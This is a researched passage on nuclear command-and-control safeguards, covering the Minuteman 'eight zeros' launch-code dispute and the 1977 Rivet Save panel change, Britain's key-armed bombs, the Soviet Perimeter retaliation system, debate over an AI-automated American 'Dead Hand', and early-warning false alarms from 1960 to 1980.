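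This official denial is specific. According to Blair (2015), Congress was also told in the document that crews had needed to receive a code before launch in the 1970s and later decades, with no mention that the equipment and procedure had changed in 1977. SAC's official history contradicts that account for the years before the change.

Nextgov also summarises Blair as alleging that the Air Force violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive. That directive, Memorandum 160, covered only weapons in NATO, so nothing SAC did with Minuteman disobeyed it.

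### What the manuals and the SAC history prove

In 2015 Blair answered the denial with documents. The first is a Minuteman operating manual with changes dated June 1973. It has a picture of a panel with eight small code wheels, which were to be set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". The manual shows that the zeros were the official setting, not a habit of Blair's unit or an error in his memory. Because the instruction applies only to normal conditions, it doesn't show what a crew would have done with the wheels in a war.

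The launch checklist in the same manual fills much of that gap. At the fifth step, a crew member turns a switch to "enable", and according to Blair, no earlier step calls for entering a code. A crew that followed the checklist would have left the wheels at zero and unlocked its missiles. Blair also says checklists told crews to make sure every wheel showed zero, but he does not quote that instruction, so the claim rests on his recollection.

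In a manual dated March 1978, the wheels rest at a new setting, P7 repeated six times, and an added step requires a crew member to insert an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair says that no earlier manual in the series, back to 1962, mentions an unlock code. But judging by the manual numbers, the 1973 manual is for the Minuteman II and the 1978 manual is for the Minuteman III, so the difference could be due to the missile, a possibility Blair does not discuss.

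SAC's official history for 1977 answers that objection. In the passage Blair quotes, the historians describe a project called Rivet Save, in which SAC removed the enable code from each Minuteman launch centre to end its "independent launch capability". SAC then installed a new panel that could enable missiles only after the crew received an unlock code in the emergency action message. The code must therefore have been in the centres before the project. The historians finished the volume in August 1978, decades before the dispute about zeros began, and had no reason to exaggerate an earlier weakness. This is the strongest evidence for Blair's main point, that crews before 1977 already had everything they needed to unlock their missiles.

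However, the history does not prove that the code itself was eight zeros. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available for transmission to the missiles. The launch centre's equipment may therefore have held a real code, which it could send only when the wheels were set to zeros. If so, the Air Force could truthfully deny that eight zeros had ever enabled a missile, even though, as Blair said, a crew had only to leave the wheels at zero and turn a switch. A wiring description of the old panel would confirm or refute this inference. Either way, the crew needed no secret from outside, so the difference does not affect the missiles' safety.

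Michael Maggelet, a former PAL technician, rejects the story on other grounds. In *US Nuclear Weapons Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* (Maggelet, 2019), he objects that the Minuteman panel has six code wheels, so nobody could have set it to eight zeros. But six wheels would match the 1978 setting of six P7s, so he is probably describing the panel that replaced the one in the 1973 manual.

The zeros were used for at most fifteen years, though the length of the period is less certain than the practice itself. The 1973 manual documents the zeros for that year, and Rivet Save gives the end date. The earlier years depend on Blair's reading of the older manuals. In Gizmodo's account, the zeros began only after McNamara left office in 1968.

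### Why SAC changed the panels

Strategic Air Command (SAC) changed the system to save staff. Its *SAC Missile Chronology 1939-1988* records that Air Force headquarters authorised Rivet Save in September 1974. The plan would cut about 600 people from the Minuteman crews, a third of their strength, by shortening each shift from 36 to 24 hours and letting one crew member sleep during it. This would leave the other officer alone with the controls, so SAC needed equipment that would keep watch in place of the second officer. The Air Force approved production of the new panel in February 1976, and SAC made the staff cuts between October 1977 and March 1978.

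Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty for years, breaking the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons, and that the Air Force had tolerated it. If so, the safeguard meant to make up for the missing outside code had already weakened.

In 2004 Blair had implied a different cause. He described the letters he wrote to the Air Force after leaving it and a 1977 article with Garry Brewer about terrorists seizing launch centres. He then noted that SAC activated the locks the same year. Bellovin took this as a swift official response to the article. That cannot be right, because the Air Force had authorised the work almost three years before the article appeared. SAC corrected the old arrangement as a by-product of a plan to employ fewer people, and nothing in the chronology or the quoted history suggests that anyone reviewed it because it was old.

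### What the missing code left in place

Knowing the zeros was not enough to start a nuclear war, though some popular versions of the story imply that it was. AMU Edge, a website of American Military University, cites the National Museum of the Air Force in listing other barriers: a locked safe, two keys whose locks were 12 feet apart, and the need for agreement from a second launch centre or an airborne command post. The safe also held the authentication codes. According to Maggelet, a launch required four officers in two separate places.

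All of these barriers relied on the crews. Authentication allows an honest crew to reject a forged order, but it cannot restrain officers who have decided to act without a valid order. Blair told the Park Service that one night in October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, his crew received a valid order to raise its alert level. The two officers opened the safe, took out the keys and the authentication codes, and strapped themselves into their chairs. With the panel of that time, everything they needed to unlock the missiles was in the room. They lacked only an order to launch and the agreement of another crew.

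A launch code withheld from the crews adds a barrier that fails for different reasons than human checks do. Tiredness, fear or conspiracy among the crews can defeat several human checks at once, but none of these gives the crews a code they have never seen. Apart from advance orders to commanders, only the president could authorise a Minuteman launch, as the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* notes. However, the equipment in the launch centre did not enforce that rule before 1977.

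The new panels did not give the president the unlock code either. Blair told the Park Service that only the military holds the missiles' unlock codes, and that the president's codes are neither necessary nor sufficient to start a nuclear war. Rivet Save moved the ability to unlock missiles from hundreds of junior officers to far fewer people at higher headquarters. American missile submarines went even longer without an outside code.

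### How an unchanged code loses its value

A secret code weakens as people who know it leave the job, even if nobody guesses it. The following calculation illustrates how fast. SAC's figures imply about 1,800 Minuteman crew members before the cuts, since 600 was a third of the total. Suppose that 450 of them leave each year and 450 newcomers learn the code, and that each person who knows it has a one in 100,000 chance a year of disclosing it to an unauthorized person. The turnover and disclosure figures are invented.

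If the Air Force replaces the code every year, 1,800 people know the current one. If it never replaces the code, the number who know it grows by 450 a year and reaches 8,100 in the fifteenth year, of whom 6,300 have left the job. The risk depends on the total time people have known the code, which is 1,800 person-years for a code that lasts one year and 1,800 + 2,250 + … + 8,100 = 74,250 person-years for one that lasts fifteen. If the chance of disclosure is 0.00001 per person-year, the chance of at least one disclosure over n person-years is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

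| Illustrative result in year fifteen | New code every year | Same code for fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| People who know the current code | 1,800 | 8,100 |
| Chance that the current code has leaked | 1.8% | 52% |
| Chance that any code has leaked since year one | 24% | 52% |
| How long a leaked code stays useful | Until the next yearly change | Indefinitely |

Former crew members account for only part of the gap. Even if they all kept silent for life, there would still be a 24% chance that the fixed code had leaked, because the people in post had fifteen years in which to let it slip. Changing the code every year does not prevent such slips, but it makes a leaked code useless once it is replaced.

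The percentages would change with the invented disclosure rate, and real leaks are not independent, since one careless unit might produce several. The comparison is more reliable than the percentages because the fixed code in this example builds up about 41 times as much exposure as a code that lasts a year, whatever the disclosure rate.

For the Minuteman zeros, the calculation is if anything too optimistic, because the setting was printed in a manual that Blair describes as unclassified. But a former officer who remembered the enable code still could not have launched a missile without getting into a launch centre and past the other barriers. The outdated code mattered most if attackers seized a launch centre, the case Blair and Brewer wrote about, or if a disloyal crew was already inside one.

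Launch codes can be at risk even when no spy is involved. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that three members of a launch crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota once fell asleep in a rest area while they had classified launch-code devices with them. The Air Force barred them from missile duty and disciplined six other officers. When a unit has left its codes unwatched for a few hours and cannot be sure that nobody copied them, replacing them limits the damage.

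### The cost of changing codes

An outdated code endangers negative control, but changing it can endanger positive control, because a valid order may fail. The U.S. Air Force's *Code change bolsters ICBM security* (2017) explains that Minuteman launch centres and missile sites both hold codes that let them communicate securely. If technicians loaded a new code at one end and an old one at the other, the missile could fail to respond to a genuine command.

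Wiesner considered a version of this problem in 1962. He acknowledged that a weapon would not work if its unlocking number never reached it, but argued that any link able to carry an order to fire could also carry the number, and that a force without such a link was under nobody's control anyway. In an emergency, headquarters could release the numbers to officers in the field. His argument deals well with getting the number to the weapon, but it does not help if someone has set the lock wrongly.

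This is the strongest argument for the zeros. If a code never changes and everyone knows it, it cannot be mismatched, and no crew will lose it in a crisis. Blair's story did not especially surprise Bellovin, because the Pentagon worried a great deal about locks or procedures that might fail in a war. The objection to SAC's choice is that it gave up the protection entirely to avoid a fault that careful work and testing could have made rare.

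Today the Air Force changes the codes once a year, accepting the risk of a mismatch and putting a lot of labour into avoiding it. US Strategic Command required a yearly change in 2004, when *Updating The Code For Doomsday* (Booher, 2004) described crews at Minot working through the missiles one by one, a week at a time, over the summer. In 2017 the U.S. Air Force said the codes were changed at least once a year. An officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes* said the change was a way to make sure "we have control of the missile at all times".

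When teams still changed the codes by hand at every silo, a single site could take up to 20 hours. Robertson reports in *Missile wings conduct remote code change with ICU II* that each of the three missile bases needed about three weeks, with hundreds of maintenance workers, guards and crew members working 14-hour days. Carrying coded parts to the silos by road was also a security risk.

Crews now change the codes remotely. The National Security Agency supplies the code material, and specialists at each base prepare the equipment. A two-person crew then makes the change for its squadron in one eight-hour shift. Noffsinger reports that the new method saves 360 hours a year of moving codes by road. The upgrade that made this possible began in 2004 and did not reach the whole force until 2024.

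Robertson quotes a security commander who considers the new method more secure by design. That is plausible, since fewer sites are open and fewer parts are in transit. But an error in a remote change could in principle affect many silos at once, while a technician who loads the wrong part affects only one. Neither Robertson nor Noffsinger gives an error rate for either method, so it is hard to say whether mismatches have become less likely.

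### The keys to Britain's bombs

Britain relied on its officers for much longer. Until 1998, the Royal Air Force could arm its nuclear bombs with just a small metal key, of the kind that fits a bicycle lock, as the BBC programme *Newsnight* reported in November 2007. *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, an article by the programme's producer, Jones, adds that the bomb had no other security and that the armed forces had resisted proposals from civilian officials to fit PALs. The Ministry of Defence replied that it designs British weapons "first and foremost to be secure and safe".

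Schneier (2007), in *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod*, and Smith (2007), in *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, repeat the finding, but both draw on the same broadcast and so do not confirm it independently. Schneier, a security specialist, points out that most of the protection was procedural. Guards, fences and rules about who could go near a bomb served the same purpose as the coded locks on American weapons in Europe.

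An officer who changes jobs can hand in a key but may still remember a code. A key also needs no message from headquarters and no yearly replacement, so a crew that had lost contact could still have armed its bomb. For the same reason, having the key didn't show that the government had given an order. Anyone who got past the guards with a key, or a copy of one, faced no further barrier on the weapon. The RAF never had to decide whether to replace the keys, because it retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998.

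## Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system that outlived the Soviet Union

Perimeter is a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation after an attack has killed the country's leaders. Like Eisenhower's advance orders, it gave subordinates launch authority that they could use only if they lost contact with the leadership. Eisenhower's commanders had to judge whether an attack had happened, whereas Perimeter used sensors to detect one and had rockets to transmit the launch order directly to the missiles. The system reportedly entered service in 1985 and may still be working in Russia. According to the better-sourced accounts, a small crew in a bunker makes the final decision, although Western writers often call the system the Dead Hand and describe it as fully automatic.

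### Why Soviet leaders wanted it

In the 1970s Soviet leaders had to plan for an attack that might kill them before they could respond. They relied on launch on warning, firing their missiles as soon as radars and satellites indicated an attack, before the enemy warheads landed. This policy left them only minutes to decide and exposed them to false alarms. It also required a leader fit to make the decision. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay by Beudot that relies heavily on David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, says that Leonid Brezhnev dreaded having to order a retaliatory strike. Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country from 1984 to 1985, spent most of his time in office in a hospital bed.

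Planners also worried about officers lower in the chain of command. In exercises, many officers who received a launch order tried to call headquarters to check that it was real. When Soviet forces once went on high alert by accident, all but one officer either called to confirm or did nothing. Beudot treats this hesitation as a weakness in command that Perimeter would bypass. But it was also a good safeguard against a mistaken launch, and a system that sent orders straight to the missiles would remove it.

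Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who interviewed former Soviet officials, put more weight on fear of Ronald Reagan. Slashdot's *Soviets Built a Doomsday Machine; It's Still Alive* quotes his article, in which he writes that Moscow came to believe the new American leadership was willing to start a nuclear war. Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space added to the alarm. Beudot writes that Soviet leaders also feared the American Pershing II missile, which they thought could destroy Moscow within six minutes of launch from Western Europe. These fears may explain why the Soviet Union finished Perimeter, but they can't explain why it started the project, because Beudot dates the first research to 1974, seven years before Reagan took office and nine before the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany.

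### The reported sequence

The published accounts agree on most of the steps:

1. In a crisis, a higher authority switches the system on. Hoffman calls this the "permission sanction", in a passage quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. Duty officers hurry to a deep underground bunker, a hardened concrete globe.
2. Sensors search for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, such as ground shock, light, radiation and a jump in air pressure.
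3. If they find such signs, the equipment checks whether its links to the General Staff, the military high command, still work. If they do, and no further sign of attack appears for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which summarises Thompson. The designers reasoned that someone alive could still give the order.
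4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to the officers in the bunker.
5. The officers fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters. The rockets climb about thirty miles and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, which can take off even if their own crews are dead.

The Soviet Union tested the last step of Perimeter on 13 November 1984. P. D. Smith's *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real* describes a rocket that left Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. About forty minutes later, an R-36M intercontinental missile rose from a silo in Kazakhstan. Western spy satellites monitored the launch.

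A loss of communications alone could be enough for Eisenhower's Atlantic commander to retaliate. Perimeter also required physical signs of an explosion and permission given during the crisis.

The United States also had a rocket relay, the Emergency Rocket Communications System. The Air Force replaced the warheads on a few Minuteman II missiles in Missouri with radio transmitters. If ordinary links failed, a crew could record an emergency action message and launch one of these missiles to broadcast it over a wide area. The system had no sensors and could not determine whether an attack had occurred. Its broadcast went to crews, who still had to authenticate the order and turn their keys, whereas Perimeter's went directly to the missiles. The Air Force retired the American system in 1991, when it took the Minuteman IIs off alert.

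### Where the witnesses disagree

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, brought Perimeter to public attention in 1993 after interviewing Russian specialists. Hoffman and Thompson published fuller accounts in 2009. Both drew on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces who had helped build the system, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes Yarynich glancing over his shoulder in a Washington restaurant and whispering that Perimeter is "very, very nice". He knew the system directly, but he also had a reason to present his own work as sensible.

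According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic Dead Hand, in which a computer would launch the missiles without any human decision, but instead built Perimeter, which left the decision to the officers in the bunker. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, was less certain that a person was always involved. He thought interviews about the system raised the possibility that it could fire the whole arsenal based on its sensor data. Beudot also leaves open whether an automatic mode exists. A possibility raised in interviews is weaker evidence than the account of a man who worked on the system, but a hidden mode in secret equipment is hard to rule out.

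Beudot puts three officers in the bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson, describes a single man with a launch button. The difference matters for safety because a lone officer can act on an impulse that two others might stop. Beudot also says the system is permanently on alert, which seems to conflict with the need to switch it on in a crisis. Both could be true if the sensors always run but the crew cannot use the command rockets without permission.

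Yarynich and Hoffman disagree about how much protection the crew offered. Yarynich called it a "last layer of sanity" and thought officers might refuse to launch, since retaliation would be pointless once half the globe was gone. Hoffman expected a well-drilled crew to press the button once the conditions on its short checklist were met. Thompson (2009) also doubted that an officer surrounded by signs of his country's destruction would hesitate. When Thompson asked what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." Yarynich had helped build the safeguard and still could not predict his own choice, so it is unwise to count on another officer refusing to launch.

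### Evidence that it is still in service

The most direct official statement came from Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, who told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. According to Knowt's *Russian thinking on AI integration*, a set of study notes, Karakaev distinguished between "automated" systems for delivering combat orders, which need human input, and "automatic" ones, which act by themselves, and described the Russian system as automated. The notes are a weak source, but the distinction fits Hoffman's account of Perimeter.

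Other statements are less informative. Thompson told ABC News (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, 2009) that the system was still in place but on lower alert. In November 2020 President Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems, however modern they might already be. The Moscow Times (2020) mentioned Perimeter in its report on the meeting, but its information about the system came from earlier press accounts, not from Putin's remarks. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, published by New Paradigms Forum, states that Russia has kept the system in service, with the qualifier "as far as I know".

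In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, alluded to the dangers of the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, believes the presidential administration permits or encourages statements by figures like Medvedev as signals to Western and Russian audiences. His allusion is therefore good evidence that Moscow was content for foreigners to think about Perimeter. It reveals almost nothing about the equipment's condition, because the threat would be equally useful if the system no longer worked.

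Karakaev was in a position to know, so Perimeter probably still existed in some form in 2011. He did not say whether its sensors worked, whether its checks were the same as in 1985, or who could switch it on.

### What would be out of date

The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The silo used in Perimeter's 1984 test stood in Kazakhstan, which is now an independent country without nuclear weapons. Russia must at least have removed the lost missile fields from the network. It may also have had to replace sensors if any stood in the other former republics, but the public accounts do not say where the sensors were.

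Perimeter's hardware may be its least outdated part. Yarynich told Thompson that the system was "continuously being upgraded", and Putin's remarks in 2020 suggest that Russia has spent money on nuclear command in general. But new transmitters and sensors can still operate under Perimeter's old rule that a nuclear explosion on home soil and silence from the General Staff together mean an enemy state has destroyed the leadership.

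That inference was fairly safe in 1985, when few actors could have caused both events. Beudot points out that the designers did not consider terrorism or cyberattack. Today one group could set off a stolen or improvised nuclear bomb while an unrelated cyberattack disabled military communications. Perimeter could also miss a real attack. Russia's 2024 policy on nuclear deterrence names hypersonic weapons, drones, directed energy weapons and anti-satellite weapons among the threats, according to Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow foreign-policy journal. An attack with such weapons might kill the leaders or cut their communications without any nuclear explosion for the sensors to detect.

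The rules for activation are harder to assess. The right to give the permission sanction may have passed through several offices since 1985. It is unclear whether a permission lapses when the crisis ends or stays in force until someone withdraws it. If it stays in force, a forgotten permission could leave one of the three conditions already met, even if the equipment works correctly. The command rockets must also transmit orders that the missiles will accept, so when technicians change the codes in the missiles, they must change those in the rockets too.

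### Whether it made a hasty launch less likely

Thompson argues that the Soviet Union built Perimeter partly to restrain its own leaders, or, in words reprinted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), "to deter themselves". Suppose radar reports incoming missiles and the leader has ten minutes to decide. If the alarm is real and he waits, the attack may leave nobody alive to order a reply. If the alarm is false and he launches, he has started a nuclear war by mistake. With Perimeter switched on, waiting is less risky because retaliation no longer depends on his survival, so he has more reason to wait.

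This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because Perimeter protects only the order to retaliate, not the missiles. A leader who expects the attack to destroy his silos still has a reason to fire before it lands. This was a serious concern because land-based missiles made up a large part of the Soviet arsenal, with 1,398 launchers in 1985.

Russian practice after 1985 suggests that the pressure to launch quickly remained. In January 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. According to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, the alert activated the briefcases that connect Russia's leaders to the nuclear command network, including President Boris Yeltsin's, and started a countdown to a launch decision. The crisis ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline. Yeltsin waited, as Thompson's argument would predict, but no public evidence shows that Perimeter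 influenced him. Russia would also have had little need to keep missiles on high alert if it had trusted Perimeter completely, yet in 2021 RECNA, a research centre at Nagasaki University, cited an estimate that Russia had about 160 ballistic missiles on high alert, able to launch within 15 minutes.

The Soviet Union kept the system secret, which seems to defeat the purpose of a deterrent. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Thompson argues that the system was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who knew about it, and that they feared the United States would find a way to disable it. But the secrecy was risky, because an American planner who had never heard of Perimeter might have believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, which would have made a first strike more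 attractive.

False inputs are a danger too, although Perimeter was less exposed to them than launch on warning was. The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983 would not have met its conditions, because no warhead exploded. Requiring several signs also makes a chance error much less likely. If, to use invented rates, false sensor readings and unexplained losses of communication each occurred on one day in 1,000, they would coincide by chance on only one day in a million. But this assumes that the two events are unrelated. An accidental nuclear explosion at a base near Moscow could produce genuine shock, light and radiation and also cut the links to the General Staff. Accurate sensor readings would then lead to the false conclusion that the country was under attack. The missiles would presumably fly to targets chosen in advance, whoever was responsible for the explosion, as they would have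 under the American orders before 1968.

A mistaken launch would be almost impossible to stop. The crew would by definition be out of contact with anyone who could correct the mistake, and nobody could recall the missiles once the command rockets had broadcast their launch orders.

The decision to switch Perimeter on could also rest on bad information. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that supported their existing view of American aggression, and its biased results contributed to a Soviet alert during a NATO exercise in 1983. Results from a similar program could have led leaders to activate Perimeter when no attack was coming.

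### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on nuclear strategy, argue that the United States needs a system like Perimeter. They point out that much of the American command system dates from a time when Soviet missiles would have flown from deep inside Soviet territory, giving leaders time to react. They say that newer Russian and Chinese weapons are removing that time. They propose "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", and they repeated the argument in a later article.

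Their diagnosis is a reasonable example of an outdated assumption, but it does not justify automation. The United States has missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack and aircraft that could pass on orders, so its ability to retaliate depends less on a decision in the first few minutes. The succession plans of the Carter and Reagan years also address the loss of a president without handing the decision to a computer.

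Few specialists support automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz found that even scholars optimistic about AI in nuclear command mostly want people to keep that decision. They cite Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see several uses for AI in deterrence but insist on a "human in the loop" for any use of nuclear weapons. The optimists make a stronger case for AI that improves warning data, giving leaders more time to think.

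Critics of automated launch warn that computers can act before anyone has time to notice a mistake. Even if a person has to approve the result, the approval may be worthless because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's conclusion without checking it. An enemy or a third party could also hack the system. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command chose to do so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack.

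A machine-learning system would have a further problem that Perimeter avoided by using written rules. As AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out, there is no data on fighting nuclear wars, so its developers would have to train the system on simulations, which would contain their own guesses about how a war might begin.

Two American commentators' proposal for an American Dead Hand drew attention in Russia, although Washington never adopted it. In *The 2021 UK PONI Papers*, edited by Alecsandru, the researcher Lydia Wachs analysed 50 Russian sources, including articles in the defence ministry's main journal. The Russian writers generally wanted people to keep control of nuclear weapons, but they did not specify how much control or discuss automation bias. One article from January 2021 cited the idea of an American Dead Hand as a sign that some American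 experts thought otherwise. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind may push a nuclear state towards more automation or towards launch on warning.

### Whether automated threats are more believable

Perimeter was meant to punish an attack on the Soviet homeland. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a government could also use automation to get its way in a crisis it had started. Threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are hard to believe because carrying them out would invite the threatening country's own destruction. A leader might therefore gain by handing the decision to a computer that will launch whatever the consequences. The usual comparison is to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car so that the other has to swerve.

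*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments in which participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, people decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has switched the system on. The researchers chose Russia partly because of Perimeter and partly because, unlike the other large nuclear powers, it has made no public commitment to human control.

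In the two public studies, each person read one version. Because few Members of Parliament (MPs) took part, each of them read both, in random order.

| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Support for NATO military action | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation; 20% strongly opposed action, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher with automation |
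| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher with automation |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

In the first public study, the researchers told people that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the second study because it may have exaggerated the effect.

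The results for MPs are the most relevant to government policy and the hardest to interpret. Automation made MPs less willing to fight, although they did not think it made a nuclear attack more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. The experiment did not test either explanation. With only 117 MPs, a nine-point difference is about ten people, so the finding needs repeating.

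*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz's (2026) summary for a wider audience, states that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. However, the effect on credibility did not appear among MPs, and the second public study did not clearly show the effect on willingness to back down. The academic paper describes the evidence more carefully, as "somewhat inconsistent".

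Even where automation worked, it did not work very well. In the first public study, 42% to 47% of people still supported military action despite the threat. Participants also knew from the intelligence agencies that the system was on, whereas a real adversary would have to wonder whether the computer was running and whether someone in Moscow could still override it. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a small chance that the claim is true might frighten an opponent. They do not recommend that any country build such a system, because it would add to the risk of nuclear war.

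## Warning and air-defence software used outside its design assumptions, 1960 to 2003

Nobody outside Russia can tell how well Perimeter would work in a situation its designers did not foresee, but several ordinary warning and air-defence systems have been used in such situations. Between 1960 and 1983, wrong assumptions about what sensors would detect or how crews would use the equipment put American nuclear forces on alert and set off a Soviet alarm. In most of these cases, no part had broken. Wrong assumptions in the Patriot air-defence system contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers in 1991 and three allied airmen in 2003.

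### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960 an American radar at Thule, in Greenland, detected the moon rising over Norway and mistakenly reported a Soviet missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the radar reported a massive attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, it reported dozens of missiles and NORAD went to its highest level of alert.

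Radar measures an object's distance by the time its echo takes to return. An echo from a missile 3,000 miles away takes about a thirtieth of a second, while one from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. If the designers have not allowed for such a late echo, the equipment can match it to a more recent pulse and place the moon within missile range. This is probably what happened at Thule. The figure of 99.9 percent was worthless in these conditions because a program can compare only the explanations its programmers have included. If they had not included the moon, the program could rate an attack as nearly certain.

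The alarm also made little political sense, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time and was unlikely to have ordered an attack on the country he was visiting. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff quickly understood that the report was false. The United States was only then bringing the radar's network into service, so age did not cause the mistake. A few days of ordinary operation exposed an assumption that testing had missed.

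### Unsuitable computers at NORAD

NORAD's underground command post at Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, opened in 1966. According to the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, officials already knew that its computers would not meet the growing demands of missile warning for long (GAO 1981). NORAD began planning replacements at once, in a programme called 427M. The programme's cost overruns had exceeded $100 million by the time GAO published *NORAD's Information Processing Improvement Program* (1978).

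GAO's main complaints in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) were that too many offices shared the management and that the new computers did not suit the work. In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force had decided, over NORAD's protests, that it must use the same standard computers as other military commands. Those computers were poor at real-time work, or processing data as fast as it arrives, so programmers had to write extra software at a cost of nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of NORAD's software resources. NORAD still had to postpone 49 specific requirements for missile warning, and it tracked most of the 4,000 or so objects in orbit with less accurate methods than it had planned.

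In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater put more blame on federal purchasing rules, which treated warning computers like payroll computers. They found that the system was conceived in 1968 but did not come into use until 1979, and wrote that such equipment was usually obsolete before anyone used it. GAO disagreed about the cause. Its auditors compared the programme month by month with a typical one and found that the purchase had taken the normal 34 months. Most of the delay came afterwards, when adapting the software took 69 months instead of 12. GAO's explanation is more convincing because it shows when the delay occurred. On either account, NORAD's warning system was already inadequate when it came into use in 1979.

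### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

Warning staff dealt with misleading signals every day. Warning satellites pick up natural phenomena that resemble a launch, so someone has to judge each detection. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences held in 1979 on detections that might have threatened North America, besides 1,544 routine ones. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. The National Security Archive describes one held on 3 October 1979, after a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile. As of October 1980, nobody had called the final stage, a missile attack conference that would include the president.

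On 9 November 1979 a much more convincing attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Because several command posts saw the same thing, it did not look like a local fault. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that missile crews went to their highest level of alert and bomber crews boarded their planes.

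Officers dismissed the alarm after six minutes, when satellite data showed no missiles. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. They had a reason to make their performance look good, but launching aircraft as a precaution does not contradict their account.

Documents that the National Security Archive published suggest that NORAD was using its 427M computers to test software that simulated a Soviet attack, and that the simulated data passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the transfer, and his staff could not reproduce it exactly. Press reports, however, blamed someone for loading the wrong tape.

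The programmers had designed the simulation to resemble an attack, so officers could recognise it as false only by using data that had not passed through the affected computers. NORAD had seen the danger of testing on a live system and had asked for a separate computer, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million setting up a separate test centre in Colorado Springs.

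### A failed chip and a misleading message, June 1980

The next serious false alarm did begin with a broken part. At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews still went to their aircraft and started the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based Soviet missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched ones.

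Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give their reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack.
- Different command posts were receiving very different numbers.

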